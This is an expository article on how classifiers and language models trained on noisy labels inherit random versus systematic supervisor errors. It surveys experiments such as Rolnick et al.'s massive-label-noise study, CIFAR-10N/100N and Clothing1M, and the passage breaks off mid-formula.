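# What strong learners inherit from random and systematic errors in supervision

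## Random and systematic errors, and what a learner does with each

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from examples that come with answers. These answers come from people, programs and, increasingly, other models. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, report that 8.0% to 38.5% of the answers in real-world datasets are wrong. A model trained on such data can end up better than the source of its answers, or it can learn the mistakes too, and the number of mistakes is a poor guide to which will happen.

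Suppose two annotators each label a large collection of product reviews as positive or negative to train a model. The first understands every review but hits the wrong key at random one time in ten. The second never slips, but works from a coding sheet that reverses the two codes for kitchen appliances, which make up a tenth of the reviews. Both sets of labels are 90% correct. With enough reviews, a model trained on the first set will classify nearly every new review correctly, while a model trained on the second will misclassify the reviews of kitchen appliances and be right 90% of the time.

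The *supervisor* is the source of the answers, and the *student* is the model that learns from them. A *label* is one answer attached to one input. Training adjusts the student to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. The loss reflects the truth only to the extent that the labels are true. The student gives a probability to every possible answer. We can get a single answer from it by taking the most probable one, which is *top-1 prediction*, or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities, which is *sampling*.

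A *random error*, such as the slipped key, is a mistake that nobody could predict from the input, even knowing the correct answer. A *systematic error*, such as the reversed codes, recurs on inputs or answers with some recognisable property. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*. In their account, ambiguous passages and inconsistent annotators produce random errors, while a language model that keeps misclassifying certain topics produces systematic ones.

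### Why the student copies the labels

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −log q, where q is the probability the student gave to that example's label. Suppose every image of a certain handwritten digit is really a one, but 80% are labeled "one" and 20% are labeled "seven". A student that puts 99% on "one" and 1% on "seven" has an average loss of 0.93 (in natural logarithms). A student that puts 80% on "one" and 20% on "seven" has an average loss of 0.50, the lowest possible for these labels. The first student is closer to the truth, but its loss is higher because it gives so little probability to the wrong labels.

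The same holds generally. If a fraction p(y | x) of the labels at input x are y, the average loss of a student with probabilities q is

−Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | x)

This equals the entropy of p, which the student cannot change, plus a term that is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, and a student flexible enough to represent any function, training therefore ends at the distribution of the labels at each input. That distribution depends on the truth and on the supervisor's habits together:

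p(y | x) = Σ_k T_ky(x) · P(true class = k | x)

Here T_ky(x) is the probability that the supervisor gives the label y to an input x whose true class is k. These probabilities form the *noise transition matrix*, which has a row for each true class and a column for each label. When the true class of an input is certain, the sum reduces to the row for that class, and the student learns that row.

Label errors can be classified by how T varies. In the simplest case T is constant, with one error rate for every class and wrong labels spread evenly over the alternatives. Song and colleagues call this *symmetric noise*. With ten classes, the correct label is still the most common at any error rate below 90%. Under *class-dependent noise*, the probability of an error depends on the true class but not on the individual example. In the survey's illustration, a dog is more likely to be labelled a cat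 than a fish. Under *instance-dependent noise*, the probability depends on the example itself, so T becomes a function of x. The first annotator's slips are symmetric noise, while the second annotator's errors are instance-dependent because T swaps the two labels only for kitchen appliances.

Most of the mathematical work assumes class-dependent noise, largely because noise that varies by input is so hard to handle. *Approximating Instance-Dependent Noise via Instance-Confidence Embedding* (2021) notes that an unrestricted T(x) with K classes has K × K entries for each input, which means a hundred unknowns per example when there are ten classes. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still describes class-dependent noise as the standard assumption, and adds the condition that each label is more likely on inputs of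 its own class than on inputs of any other. This condition can hold even when most labels for a class are wrong, as when a supervisor marks 60% of sevens as ones but never mislabels a one. A student that simply fits these labels will call the sevens ones, although someone who knew T could work the equation backwards and recover the truth.

### Where the wrong label outnumbers the right one

In the first set of reviews, the student learns to assign 90% probability to the correct label and 10% to the wrong one for every input. Top-1 prediction then always picks the correct label, which removes all the supervisor's errors. In the second set, the student learns to assign all its probability to the correct label outside the kitchen department and to the wrong label inside it, so top-1 prediction doesn't remove any of the errors.

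In cases between purely random and fully systematic error, errors fall at random but only within a recognisable part of the inputs. If the overall error rate stays at 10%, the error rate within that part rises as the part gets smaller. With two possible answers, wrong labels outnumber correct ones there once the part is less than a fifth of the inputs.

| Share of inputs on which errors fall | Wrong labels within that share | Accuracy with top-1 prediction | Accuracy with sampling |
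|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| 15% | 67% | 85% | 90% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

In the third row the student is worse than its supervisor. Two thirds of the labels in the affected part are wrong, and top-1 prediction makes the student wrong on all of it. Top-1 prediction removes errors when they are a minority of the labels, but adds to them when they are a majority. With two possible answers, an ideal student can therefore have up to twice its supervisor's error rate.

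A more encouraging general result comes from *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021), which reports that, under mild conditions, the most common noisy label for an input is also the best possible guess at its true label. Those conditions must exclude the cases in the last two rows of the table, and we cannot tell from the labels alone whether a given supervisor's mistakes meet them.

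Experiments with real networks also show that the effect of errors depends on where they fall, though less cleanly. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) compares four kinds of noise on a dataset of clothing photographs, each with 35% of the labels wrong. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 89% with either uniform or class-dependent errors. It fell to 83% when the errors were clustered among similar images, and to 76% when they fell on images that a trained network placed close to another class. Using the whole training set instead of a tenth of it raised accuracy from 82% to 89% under uniform noise, but accuracy under the noise near class boundaries went from 77% to 76%. Part of the damage from this last kind of noise may come from the choice of images, since a student most needs correct labels for images near a boundary. But the lack of improvement with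 more data is what one would expect if the student is learning the errors rather than averaging them away.

### Predictable errors and majority errors

Discussions of label noise often conflate whether an error is predictable from the input with whether the wrong label is the most common one for that input. If a supervisor relabels 20% of ones as sevens, the errors are systematic in direction, because only ones are mislabeled and they always become sevens, but you can't predict from an individual image whether it will be mislabeled. A student that predicts the most likely label (top-1) still gets ones right, because 80% of them carry the right label, while a student that samples its labels calls a fifth of ones sevens. If a supervisor instead flips a yes-or-no answer 60% of the time, the individual errors are also unpredictable, but a top-1 student learns the wrong answer every time because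 the wrong label is the more common one.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves two results about how sampling affects a student's performance relative to the experts it learns from. In the first, several experts are equally likely to label any given input. A student that minimises cross-entropy learns the average of the experts' distributions. Expected reward is linear in those distributions, so a student that samples from this average gets the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. The second result concerns a single expert who gives an optimal answer except that, with some probability below 1, he picks at random from all the answers. The optimal answers remain more probable than any other, so a student outperforms the expert if it samples at a low enough *temperature* (a setting that shifts probability towards the most likely answers).

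Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, training models on human games from which they had removed all players above a given rating. Models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when they played at a temperature close to zero. A model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap, which they connect with a lack of diversity in the data. These results fit well enough with the argument that pooling many players removes the blunders peculiar to each and keeps the ones they share. The theorems apply less directly, because they assume that every expert covers every input. Chess positions seldom repeat after about the fifteenth move, so the model has to pool across positions that are only similar.

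A real network's top-1 predictions can reproduce random label errors that an ideal student's would remove. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) took small photographs of animals and objects, changed the label of 30% of the cats from "animal" to "object", and trained a network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. An ideal top-1 student would call all cats animals, but the network called about 30% of the cats in the test set objects. Its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected. When they varied the mislabelling rate for one class from 0 to 100%, the network's error rate on that class rose roughly in step, whereas an ideal student's would have jumped from 0 to 100% when the mislabelling rate passed 50%.

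A network that has memorised its labels behaves like a sampler even if one always takes its top answer. This is probably because a new cat that resembles a mislabelled cat receives the same wrong label. Nakkiran and Bansal do not expect more data to fix this if the network also grows and still fits every label. When they stopped training a network before it had fitted the wrong labels, it did not reproduce the 30%. So minority errors vanish when a student has learned the proportions of the labels, but persist to the extent that it has memorised individual labels.

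### Errors that only some students can learn

Whether an error is systematic depends on the learner. Suppose a student counts only words of praise and complaint, and these words settle whether a review is positive. It can't tell a kettle from a novel, so it can't distinguish the reversed kitchen labels from random errors at a 10% rate, and top-1 prediction removes them all. A student that reads every word will find the kitchen department, learn the reversal, and classify reviews less accurately than the first student. However, a cruder student usually makes other mistakes of its own. An *imitable error* is a systematic error that a particular student can predict, and so can learn.

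Nakkiran and Bansal give a formal version of this idea. They call a division of the inputs *distinguishable* if a model from a given family, trained on a given number of examples, can sort new inputs into the right parts with high probability. They conjecture that a network which fits all its training labels will reproduce the mix of labels within every part it can distinguish. A simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs did not reproduce the cat errors.

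Stronger students copy more of the errors in their labels in some experiments and fewer in others. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021), the predictions of higher-capacity image models reflected systematic label errors more than those of smaller models did. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied the effect named in the title, in which a stronger student trained only on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. In their experiments, larger language models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. Evidently, a greater capacity to represent an error does not always make a model more likely to learn it.

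The supervisor in such an experiment is itself a model, and if it always gives the same answer to the same input, none of its errors are strictly random. Burns and colleagues observe that infinite data should then lead to perfect imitation. Actual students fall short of this for several reasons. With finite data, they see few labels near any one input and have to generalise from examples that may not share the error. Early stopping ends training after the student has learned the broad pattern but before it has learned the exceptions. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of other material, may already have given the student a good representation of the task, which even faulty labels can bring out. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that learners need more data as the noise increases, so a shortage of examples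 can also hurt a student whose supervisor makes only random errors.

### Two measures

Burns and colleagues measure success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose a supervisor gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, its student gets 70 right, and the same student trained on correct labels gets 80 right. The PGR is 10/20, or 50%. For the reviews, if correct labels would produce a perfect student, the PGR is 100% with the first annotator and zero with the second. In the third row of the table, it is −50%.

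*Agreement* is the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. It can differ between students with the same PGR. The student with 70 correct answers might have kept all 60 of the supervisor's correct answers and fixed 10 of its 40 errors, so that the two agree on 90 questions. Or it might have fixed 20 errors and made 10 new ones, so that they agree on 70. The PGR is 50% in both cases, but the first student has copied 30 errors and the second 20.

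Without correct labels, people can easily mistake high agreement with noisy labels for success. In the clothing experiment, networks trained with uniform noise matched only 58% of held-out labels with the same kind of noise, but classified 89% of the clean test images correctly. Networks trained with noise near class boundaries matched 83% of held-out labels with that kind of noise, but classified only 76% of the clean test images correctly.

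## Image classifiers trained on mostly random labels

An ideal top-1 student needs the correct label to lead by only a small margin. In May 2017, Rolnick and colleagues first released experiments testing how closely real image classifiers approach this ideal. Their most extreme dataset had 100 random labels for every clean one.

### One clean label among many random ones

Rolnick and colleagues started with n correctly labelled images. For each one, they added α noisy examples, images from the same dataset with labels drawn uniformly from all the classes. The number of clean labels therefore stayed at n however much noise they added. Earlier experiments had mostly replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant fewer correct labels.

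Some random labels are correct by chance. With ten classes and α = 20, each clean label comes with 20 random ones, and on average two of those are correct. The correct class therefore gets 3 of every 21 labels (14.3%), while each of the nine wrong classes gets 2 (9.5%). About 86% of the labels are wrong, but the correct label is still more common than any other.

The table gives the highest noise level for each of the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). The accuracies are for the best network on each dataset, measured on clean test images.

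| Dataset | α | Share of labels that are correct | Share for each wrong class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | about 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | about 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the student's five most probable classes, so it is more lenient than the measure used for the other two datasets. The noise on ImageNet is also milder than it looks, because the random labels are spread over 1,000 classes, so the correct label is about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one. The MNIST result is the most striking because the correct digit is only one percentage point more common than each wrong digit.

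Larger networks tolerated more noise. On MNIST at α = 100, a perceptron (a network with no hidden layers) got about 40% of the digits right, while a four-layer convolutional network got 91%. On CIFAR-10, a network with 101 layers lost accuracy more slowly than networks with four or six. If the larger networks had used their extra capacity mainly to memorise random labels, one would expect them to tolerate less noise than the smaller ones.

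The effect of random labels also depended on which images carried them. When the noisy examples came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different categories, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only about half as much as when they came from CIFAR-10 itself. Random labels on images of pure static did not measurably reduce accuracy at any noise level. A wrong label seems to affect mostly the student's predictions for similar inputs, and no test photograph resembles static.

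### How the random labels cancel

The average loss over a very large number of these labels has a simple form. If q_k is the probability that the student gives to class k, c is the correct class and K is the number of classes, the average loss for one image is

H_α = −(1/(1 + α)) · log q_c − (α/(K(1 + α))) · Σ_k log q_k

Rolnick and colleagues' *noisy loss* has two terms. The first comes from the clean labels and is lowest when the student gives all its probability to the correct class. The second comes from the random labels and is lowest when the student gives every class the same probability. Training on the random labels therefore makes the student's predictions more uniform without favouring any particular wrong answer.

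A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy training raises or lowers each score in proportion to the gap between that class's share of the labels and the probability the student gives it. Suppose an untrained student gives each of ten classes 10%. With clean labels, the correct class has a gap of 90 points upwards and each wrong class has a gap of 10 points downwards. At α = 20 (20 random labels for each clean one), the gaps are 4.3 points upwards and 0.48 points downwards. Both are 1/21 of their size with clean labels, so the *gradient* (the direction and size of the adjustment) is smaller but has the same direction. The adjustments stop when the student gives the correct class 14.3%, which is its share of the labels. By then, top-1 prediction already picks the correct class.

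Training estimates the gradient from one small batch at a time, so the random labels cancel only approximately. Most of these experiments used batches of 128, which at α = 100 contain on average little more than one clean example. The correct labels then make up a small, consistent part of the gradient, which the student can learn from only by averaging over many examples.

Two experiments support this account. Rolnick and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with batches of 32 to 256 examples, and noise reduced accuracy less when the batches were larger. They then simulated an infinitely large batch by training on the noisy loss itself, with no random labels in the data, and accuracy did not fall as α rose. The harm in the ordinary runs thus comes from incomplete cancellation.

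The best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell as the noise increased. On CIFAR-10, the best rate for clean data made training unstable on noisy data. Smaller steps have much the same effect as larger batches, because each batch changes the student only a little and the errors average out over several batches. The main experiments used the best of several learning rates at each noise level, so the headline accuracies come from training tuned to the noise.

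### The cost in data

Random label errors cancel out only with many labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Including the random labels, the totals were about 22,000 and 510,000.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figures. Raising α from 10 to 50 weakens the gradient from the correct labels by a factor of 51/11, or about 4.6. Random fluctuations in an average shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so the student needs about 4.6², or 21, times as many labels in total to keep the same ratio of signal to noise. The share of labels guaranteed to be clean falls from one in 11 to one in 51, so the number of clean labels has to grow about 4.6 times, from 2,000 to 9,300. Rolnick and colleagues found that the number of clean labels needed grows slightly faster than in proportion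 to α.

Training fails with fewer labels than the required number. Above that number, accuracy levels off quickly, and with enough data the students reached similar results at different noise levels. The robustness in the paper's title, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, therefore depends on having enough labels, and the number needed grows roughly with the square of the noise ratio. Clean labels always worked better than the same number of noisy ones.

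### When one wrong label catches up with the right one

Real annotators favour some wrong answers over others, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested what they call structured noise. They kept α at 20 on MNIST and added a parameter δ, which controls how much the noise favours particular wrong digits. At δ = 0 all wrong digits are equally common. At δ = 1 the most common wrong digit is as common as the correct one, and the rest become less common in even steps. In different versions, they favoured the digits that a network most often confuses with the correct one, the digits it confuses with it least often, or digits chosen at random.

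Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was nearly 1, then fell to about half. An ideal top-1 student behaves the same way, since it can only guess when two labels are tied. The experiment stops at the tie, so it doesn't cover cases where a wrong label is more common than the right one.

It made little difference which digits the noise favoured, though mislabelling digits as ones they are easily confused with hurt slightly less than mislabelling them as random ones. The team suggest this may be why networks often do well on real datasets, where annotators mostly confuse related classes.

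People have since used Rolnick and colleagues' result in arguments about training on human feedback, but human mistakes need not meet any of the experiment's conditions. In all of its datasets, the label noise depends at most on an image's true class, so a badly written seven is no more likely to be labeled "one" than a clear seven is. The correct label also remains at least tied for the most common, by design. Rolnick and colleagues say that they model mistakes as a random process and exclude an adversary who chooses them.

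### Networks that memorise random labels

A few months earlier, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, had reported results that seem to conflict with this. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained ordinary image classifiers on them. One of these networks reached 100% accuracy on its training labels and 9.8% on the test set, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels.

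Zhang and colleagues also tested techniques meant to discourage memorisation, such as penalising large weights. With these techniques switched on, most networks still fitted random labels, and the ImageNet network fitted about 90% of them. They proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n d-dimensional inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a network's architecture alone cannot explain why it generalises, and adds that the result doesn't show that deep networks fail to generalise.

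The most direct comparison with the dilution experiments comes from runs in which Zhang and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label with probability p. The correct label is still the most common one at every p below 1, so an ideal top-1 student would lose no accuracy. But their networks fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with p to 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

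Part of the difference is the number of clean labels. At α = 10, there are ten random labels for every clean one. Rolnick and colleagues add random labels to the clean ones, so at this level they would still have all 50,000 clean labels from the CIFAR-10 training set, along with 500,000 random ones. Zhang and colleagues replace clean labels with random ones, which at the same level would leave only about 4,500 images certain to keep their original label. By the data requirements above, that may well be too few at this noise level.

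Repetition might also contribute. Rolnick and colleagues made their random examples by reusing the same images, so one image appears many times with contradictory labels, and no network can memorise them all. But in a test on MNIST with 2,500 clean labels, they got nearly identical results whether the noisy examples repeated those images or used new ones, so contradictory labels can't be the whole explanation.

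*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise afterwards. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, attributes this to the cancellation that Rolnick and colleagues describe, in which early gradients from mislabelled examples counteract one another while those from correct examples add up. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) points out that a network can fit a random label only by memorising it, because it cannot predict the label from the rest of the dataset.

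*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) summarises evidence for two phases. In the first, the network often predicts the true class even for training images with wrong labels. In the second, it learns those wrong labels and loses much of its earlier accuracy. Stopping training early can prevent some of this damage, and having enough data for the shared pattern to dominate throughout training probably can too. Standard precautions may not be enough at ordinary dataset sizes. When Song and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric label noise and four of these precautions, its test accuracy remained well below that of a network trained on clean labels.

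### Proofs of robustness

The robustness to uniform noise has a proof, although only for unlimited data. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, consider symmetric noise with K classes and an error rate of r. The share of label y at input x is then

p(y | x) = r/(K − 1) + (1 − rK/(K − 1)) · P(true class = y | x)

The noise multiplies every true class probability by the same number and adds the same constant. As long as the multiplier is positive, the most probable class stays the most probable. The multiplier is positive when r, the fraction of wrong labels, is below (K − 1)/K, or 90% with ten classes. In the MNIST experiment at α = 100, 89.1% of the labels are wrong, just below the limit.

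The proof also assumes that the student's probabilities converge to the label proportions as the data grow. Priebe and colleagues cite proofs that some networks do this, including some with more parameters than examples, if those are trained with the right settings. A network that memorises individual labels need not converge this way, so the theorem is compatible with the steady loss of accuracy that Zhang and colleagues observed. Priebe and colleagues did nothing to ensure convergence in their own tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but accuracy still declined very slowly until the noise approached 90%.

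The guarantee is weaker when classes have different error rates. For two classes with error rates a and b, both below one half, the student's error rate can rise to as much as

1 + 2|a − b|/(1 − 2 max(a, b))

times the lowest achievable rate. With error rates of 10% and 40%, the factor is 4. The extra errors fall on ambiguous inputs. Suppose an input has a 75% chance of belonging to the class with the 40% error rate. It gets that class's label only 47.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1), so a top-1 student picks the other class, which is wrong three times in four. If the true class of every input is certain, the lowest achievable error rate is zero and these error rates do no harm.

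### Random errors in language-model fine-tuning

Recent work has repeated such experiments on language models, which learn from large amounts of text before they see any noisy labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reversed some of the labels on Yelp reviews at random, then trained three older models, with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The table shows accuracy in percent.

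| Labels reversed | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.3 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| 20% | 90.7 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| 30% | 88.8 | 81.6 | 95.1 |
| 40% | 75.5 | 57.7 | 85.1 |

An ideal top-1 student would lose nothing at any of these noise levels. The models lost little at 20% but a good deal by 40%. Llama-2 did better at 30% than with clean labels, which suggests that individual figures are uncertain. In translation, where the noise replaced the reference with an unrelated sentence, Llama-2's score fell only from 52.0 to 50.4 at 40%. This may be the same pattern as on ImageNet, since unrelated sentences rarely supply the same wrong answer.

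In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a language model with about 395 million parameters to pick one of several options for a message, such as the department that should handle it. Trained on 2,818 clean examples, the model was right 86.9% of the time. Replacing 10% of the labels at random made no detectable difference, while replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7 points. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the same labels lost 19.5 points when 40% were replaced, so pretraining seems to help a model resist random errors.

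The label noise reduced accuracy as much as removing a large share of the training data would. With 40% of labels replaced, the model still had 1,715 correct examples, but its accuracy of 78.1% was below the 79.8% it averaged when trained on 564 clean examples alone. A dataset this small has too few examples for random errors to cancel out. The model also became less confident as the noise increased. Its average stated probability went from 6.6 points above its accuracy to 24.3 points below it. A student that learns the proportions of its labels would lose confidence in this way, but Khan and Misri also used some of the noisy labels to calibrate the model's confidence, which may account for part of the change.

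Khan and Misri then replaced 20% of the labels differently, always changing a given option to the wrong option that models most easily confused with it. The loss was 7.4 points, more than twice the loss from random replacement at the same rate. Favouring confusable digits had made little difference on MNIST, but the students there had far more labels from which to find the most common one. Khan and Misri ran each kind of replacement only once, and they note that they used the test questions to choose the confusable options, which could exaggerate the gap.

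Real disagreements in their data follow a similar pattern. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, and in about half of the disagreements on tasks with named options, it picked the confusable option. The artificial errors in both fine-tuning experiments, however, do not depend on the text's content. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025), which trains language models to detect wrong labels, describes instance-dependent noise, where errors do depend on the example, as more realistic and more challenging.

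## Image classifiers trained on real human mistakes

Researchers studying errors that depend on the example need human labels for images whose correct labels they already know. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid people to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 50,000 in each, and treated the original labels as correct because the makers of CIFAR had checked them by hand.

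### CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each image in CIFAR-10N. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and workers were paid three cents to label ten of them within two minutes. Wei and colleagues blocked workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but did not reject anyone for giving wrong labels.

Three of the label sets, Random 1 to 3, each use one worker's label per image, and about 18% of these labels are wrong. A fourth, Aggregate, uses the majority vote, which is wrong for 9% of the images. The fifth, Worst, uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one, which raises the error rate to 40%. Building Worst requires knowing the correct labels, so it doesn't resemble any real supervisor.

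If the three workers had erred independently and equally often on every image, at least one would have been wrong on 44% of the images, and the majority vote would have been wrong on at most 8.3%. The actual figures are 40% and 9%, so the workers' mistakes fall on the same images somewhat more often than independent mistakes would, and voting removes fewer of them.

In CIFAR-100N, each image has a label from one worker, who chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it. About 40% of these labels are wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong. Some of the errors are debatable. For example, the official label for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish is "flatfish", but the worker chose "man".

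### The same confusion rates with errors placed at random

Wei and colleagues then made a synthetic version of each label set. They measured how often the workers gave each label to each true class, and drew new labels at random with those probabilities. If the workers labelled 5% of deer "horse", about 5% of deer are also labelled "horse" in the synthetic set, but those deer are chosen at random. The two versions have the same noise transition matrix, so any difference between the students trained on them comes from which images in each class are mislabelled.

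The table gives the test accuracy (%) of a standard 34-layer image classifier, averaged over five runs. The same network reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100 when trained on correct labels.

| Label set | Wrong labels | Trained on workers' errors | Trained on synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 9.0 | 87.8 | 92.1 |
| Random 1 | 17.2 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| Random 2 | 18.1 | 86.5 | 91.0 |
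| Random 3 | 17.6 | 85.2 | 91.0 |
| Worst | 40.2 | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

On CIFAR-10N, the workers' errors always lowered accuracy more than synthetic errors at the same rate did, by 4.35 to 9 points. The majority-vote labels, 9% of which were wrong, lowered the network's accuracy by about 5 points. That is nearly as much as synthetic errors lowered it at a rate of 40%, which matches the error rate of the Worst labels.

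If we assume that the workers would be about as accurate on the test images as on the ones they labeled, we can also treat them as a supervisor and calculate the performance gap recovered. On Random 1, it is 22% with their real errors and 81% with the synthetic ones. On Aggregate, the student trained on the real votes is less accurate than the votes themselves (87.8% against 91.0%), presumably because it adds its own mistakes to the ones it copies.

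The gap shrinks to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100N, about the size of the variation between runs. One likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few for random errors to cancel, so even the synthetic errors lower accuracy by 20 points. Another likely reason is that the workers' errors depend less clearly on the image. Wei and colleagues sorted each class into five clusters of similar images and tested whether the workers' errors differed between clusters. They found a significant difference for every CIFAR-10N class except automobiles, but for only about half of the CIFAR-100N classes.

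Whether human or synthetic errors reduce accuracy more also depends on the training method. With ELR, which adds a penalty to the loss to make training more robust, accuracy on CIFAR-10N was 0.5 to 1.6 points higher with the workers' errors than with synthetic ones.

### How a network learns a human mistake

A network can reproduce a wrong label because it memorised that one example, or because it learned a pattern that other mislabelled examples share. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, separated the two on Random 1. They trained 1,500 networks, leaving a different random selection of images out of each. For each image x with the label y, they then estimated

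memorisation = P(network predicts y, if trained on the image) − P(network predicts y, if not trained on it)

A high score means that the network gives the label only if it has seen that image. The team expected the workers' wrong labels to score lower than the synthetic ones, but they scored higher. This happened because a score can be low in two ways. For many synthetic errors, both probabilities were low, meaning that the networks never learned the wrong label. The workers' errors more often had two high probabilities. In those cases, the networks gave the wrong label even when that image was missing from their training data, so they must have learned it from other images.

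Lim and colleagues then looked at where these errors lie, using CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, to measure how similar the images are. The errors form tight groups within their true classes. One group contains deer that the workers often labelled "horse", which is also the class closest to deer. A network trained on dozens of these deer labelled "horse" will classify the next one as a horse too. In the synthetic labels, the deer labelled "horse" have nothing in common, and their neighbours are mostly labelled "deer".

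Lim and colleagues add that the deer in this group may be moose. "Deer" would still be the best of the ten available answers, but the example would then be more about an unusual kind of animal than about workers failing to recognise an ordinary deer.

### Synthetic errors that depend on the image

With synthetic errors, researchers can vary the error rate while keeping the errors tied to image content. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained a network on correct labels and recorded how much probability it gave to wrong classes during training. They then took the images with the highest probability for a wrong class and relabeled them as that class. On MNIST, a network trained on the altered labels got 94% of test digits right with 10% of the labels wrong, 86% with 20% wrong and 66% with 40% wrong. A network that copied every error would score about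 90%, 80% and 60%, so this one copied most of them.

The networks fit these errors more easily than uniform errors at the same rate. Accuracy on correct test labels also peaked lower, and on MNIST it began to fall very early in training, so early stopping helps less with these errors.

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* shows the same contrast over a range of error rates. On its clothing photographs, raising the error rate from 5% to 45% lowered accuracy from 91% to 88% under uniform errors, and from 89% to 67% when the errors fell on images close to another class. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 2% to 6% when errors fell on images close to another class, compared with 18% to 36% under class-dependent errors. This makes sense if the network is learning the errors near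 another class as a pattern rather than memorising them.

All these generators put errors on images that are ambiguous to a network, but people may mislabel different images. Lim and colleagues therefore built *cluster-based noise*, which imitates the group of deer. It picks random points within each class and changes all the labels within a certain distance of them to the nearest other class. With 35% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a standard network reached 75% accuracy under this noise and 84% under noise near class boundaries.

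### Clothing1M

Clothing1M contains a million product photographs from shopping websites, sorted into 14 classes. A program took the labels from the text around each photograph, and about 38% are wrong. Most of the photographs have no verified label, so nobody can look up which of their labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found a way to test whether the errors depend on the image.

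Under class-dependent noise, a photograph contains no information about its label beyond its true class. The best way to predict the noisy labels of new photographs is then to recognise the true class and name the label that is most common for it. If w_k is the share of photographs in class k, no network can expect to match more than

Σ_k w_k · max_y T_ky

of the held-out labels. Using a matrix estimated from photographs with verified labels, Chen and colleagues put this limit at 61.8%. They then trained a network on half of the photographs, and it matched 84.0% of the noisy labels on the other half. They calculate that class-dependent noise would produce such a result with a probability below 10^−21250. That number treats the estimated matrix as exact, so it overstates the certainty, but an error in the estimate would have to be very large to explain 22 points. The network had evidently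 learned which photographs get which wrong labels.

### Two worlds with identical labels

Suppose that a dataset contains a group of similar animals, all with the label "horse". Two worlds would produce it:

- World A: the animals are deer, and the workers mistake every one of them for a horse.
- World B: the animals are horses, and the workers label every one of them correctly.

The images and labels are the same in both worlds, so any training method that uses only them produces the same student, which is right in one world and wrong in the other. More data of the same kind would not help, because a student can learn only p(y | x) from it. Many combinations of a true class and a matrix T(x) in the equation for the label distribution give the same p(y | x), and choosing between them requires an assumption about the errors or information from another source.

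Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, show what such an assumption can achieve. They allow any error rate for ambiguous inputs, but require that errors become rare as the true class becomes clear. If η(x) is the probability that x truly belongs to the first of two classes, the error rate for that class must stay below

c₁ · (1 − η(x))^(1 + c₂)

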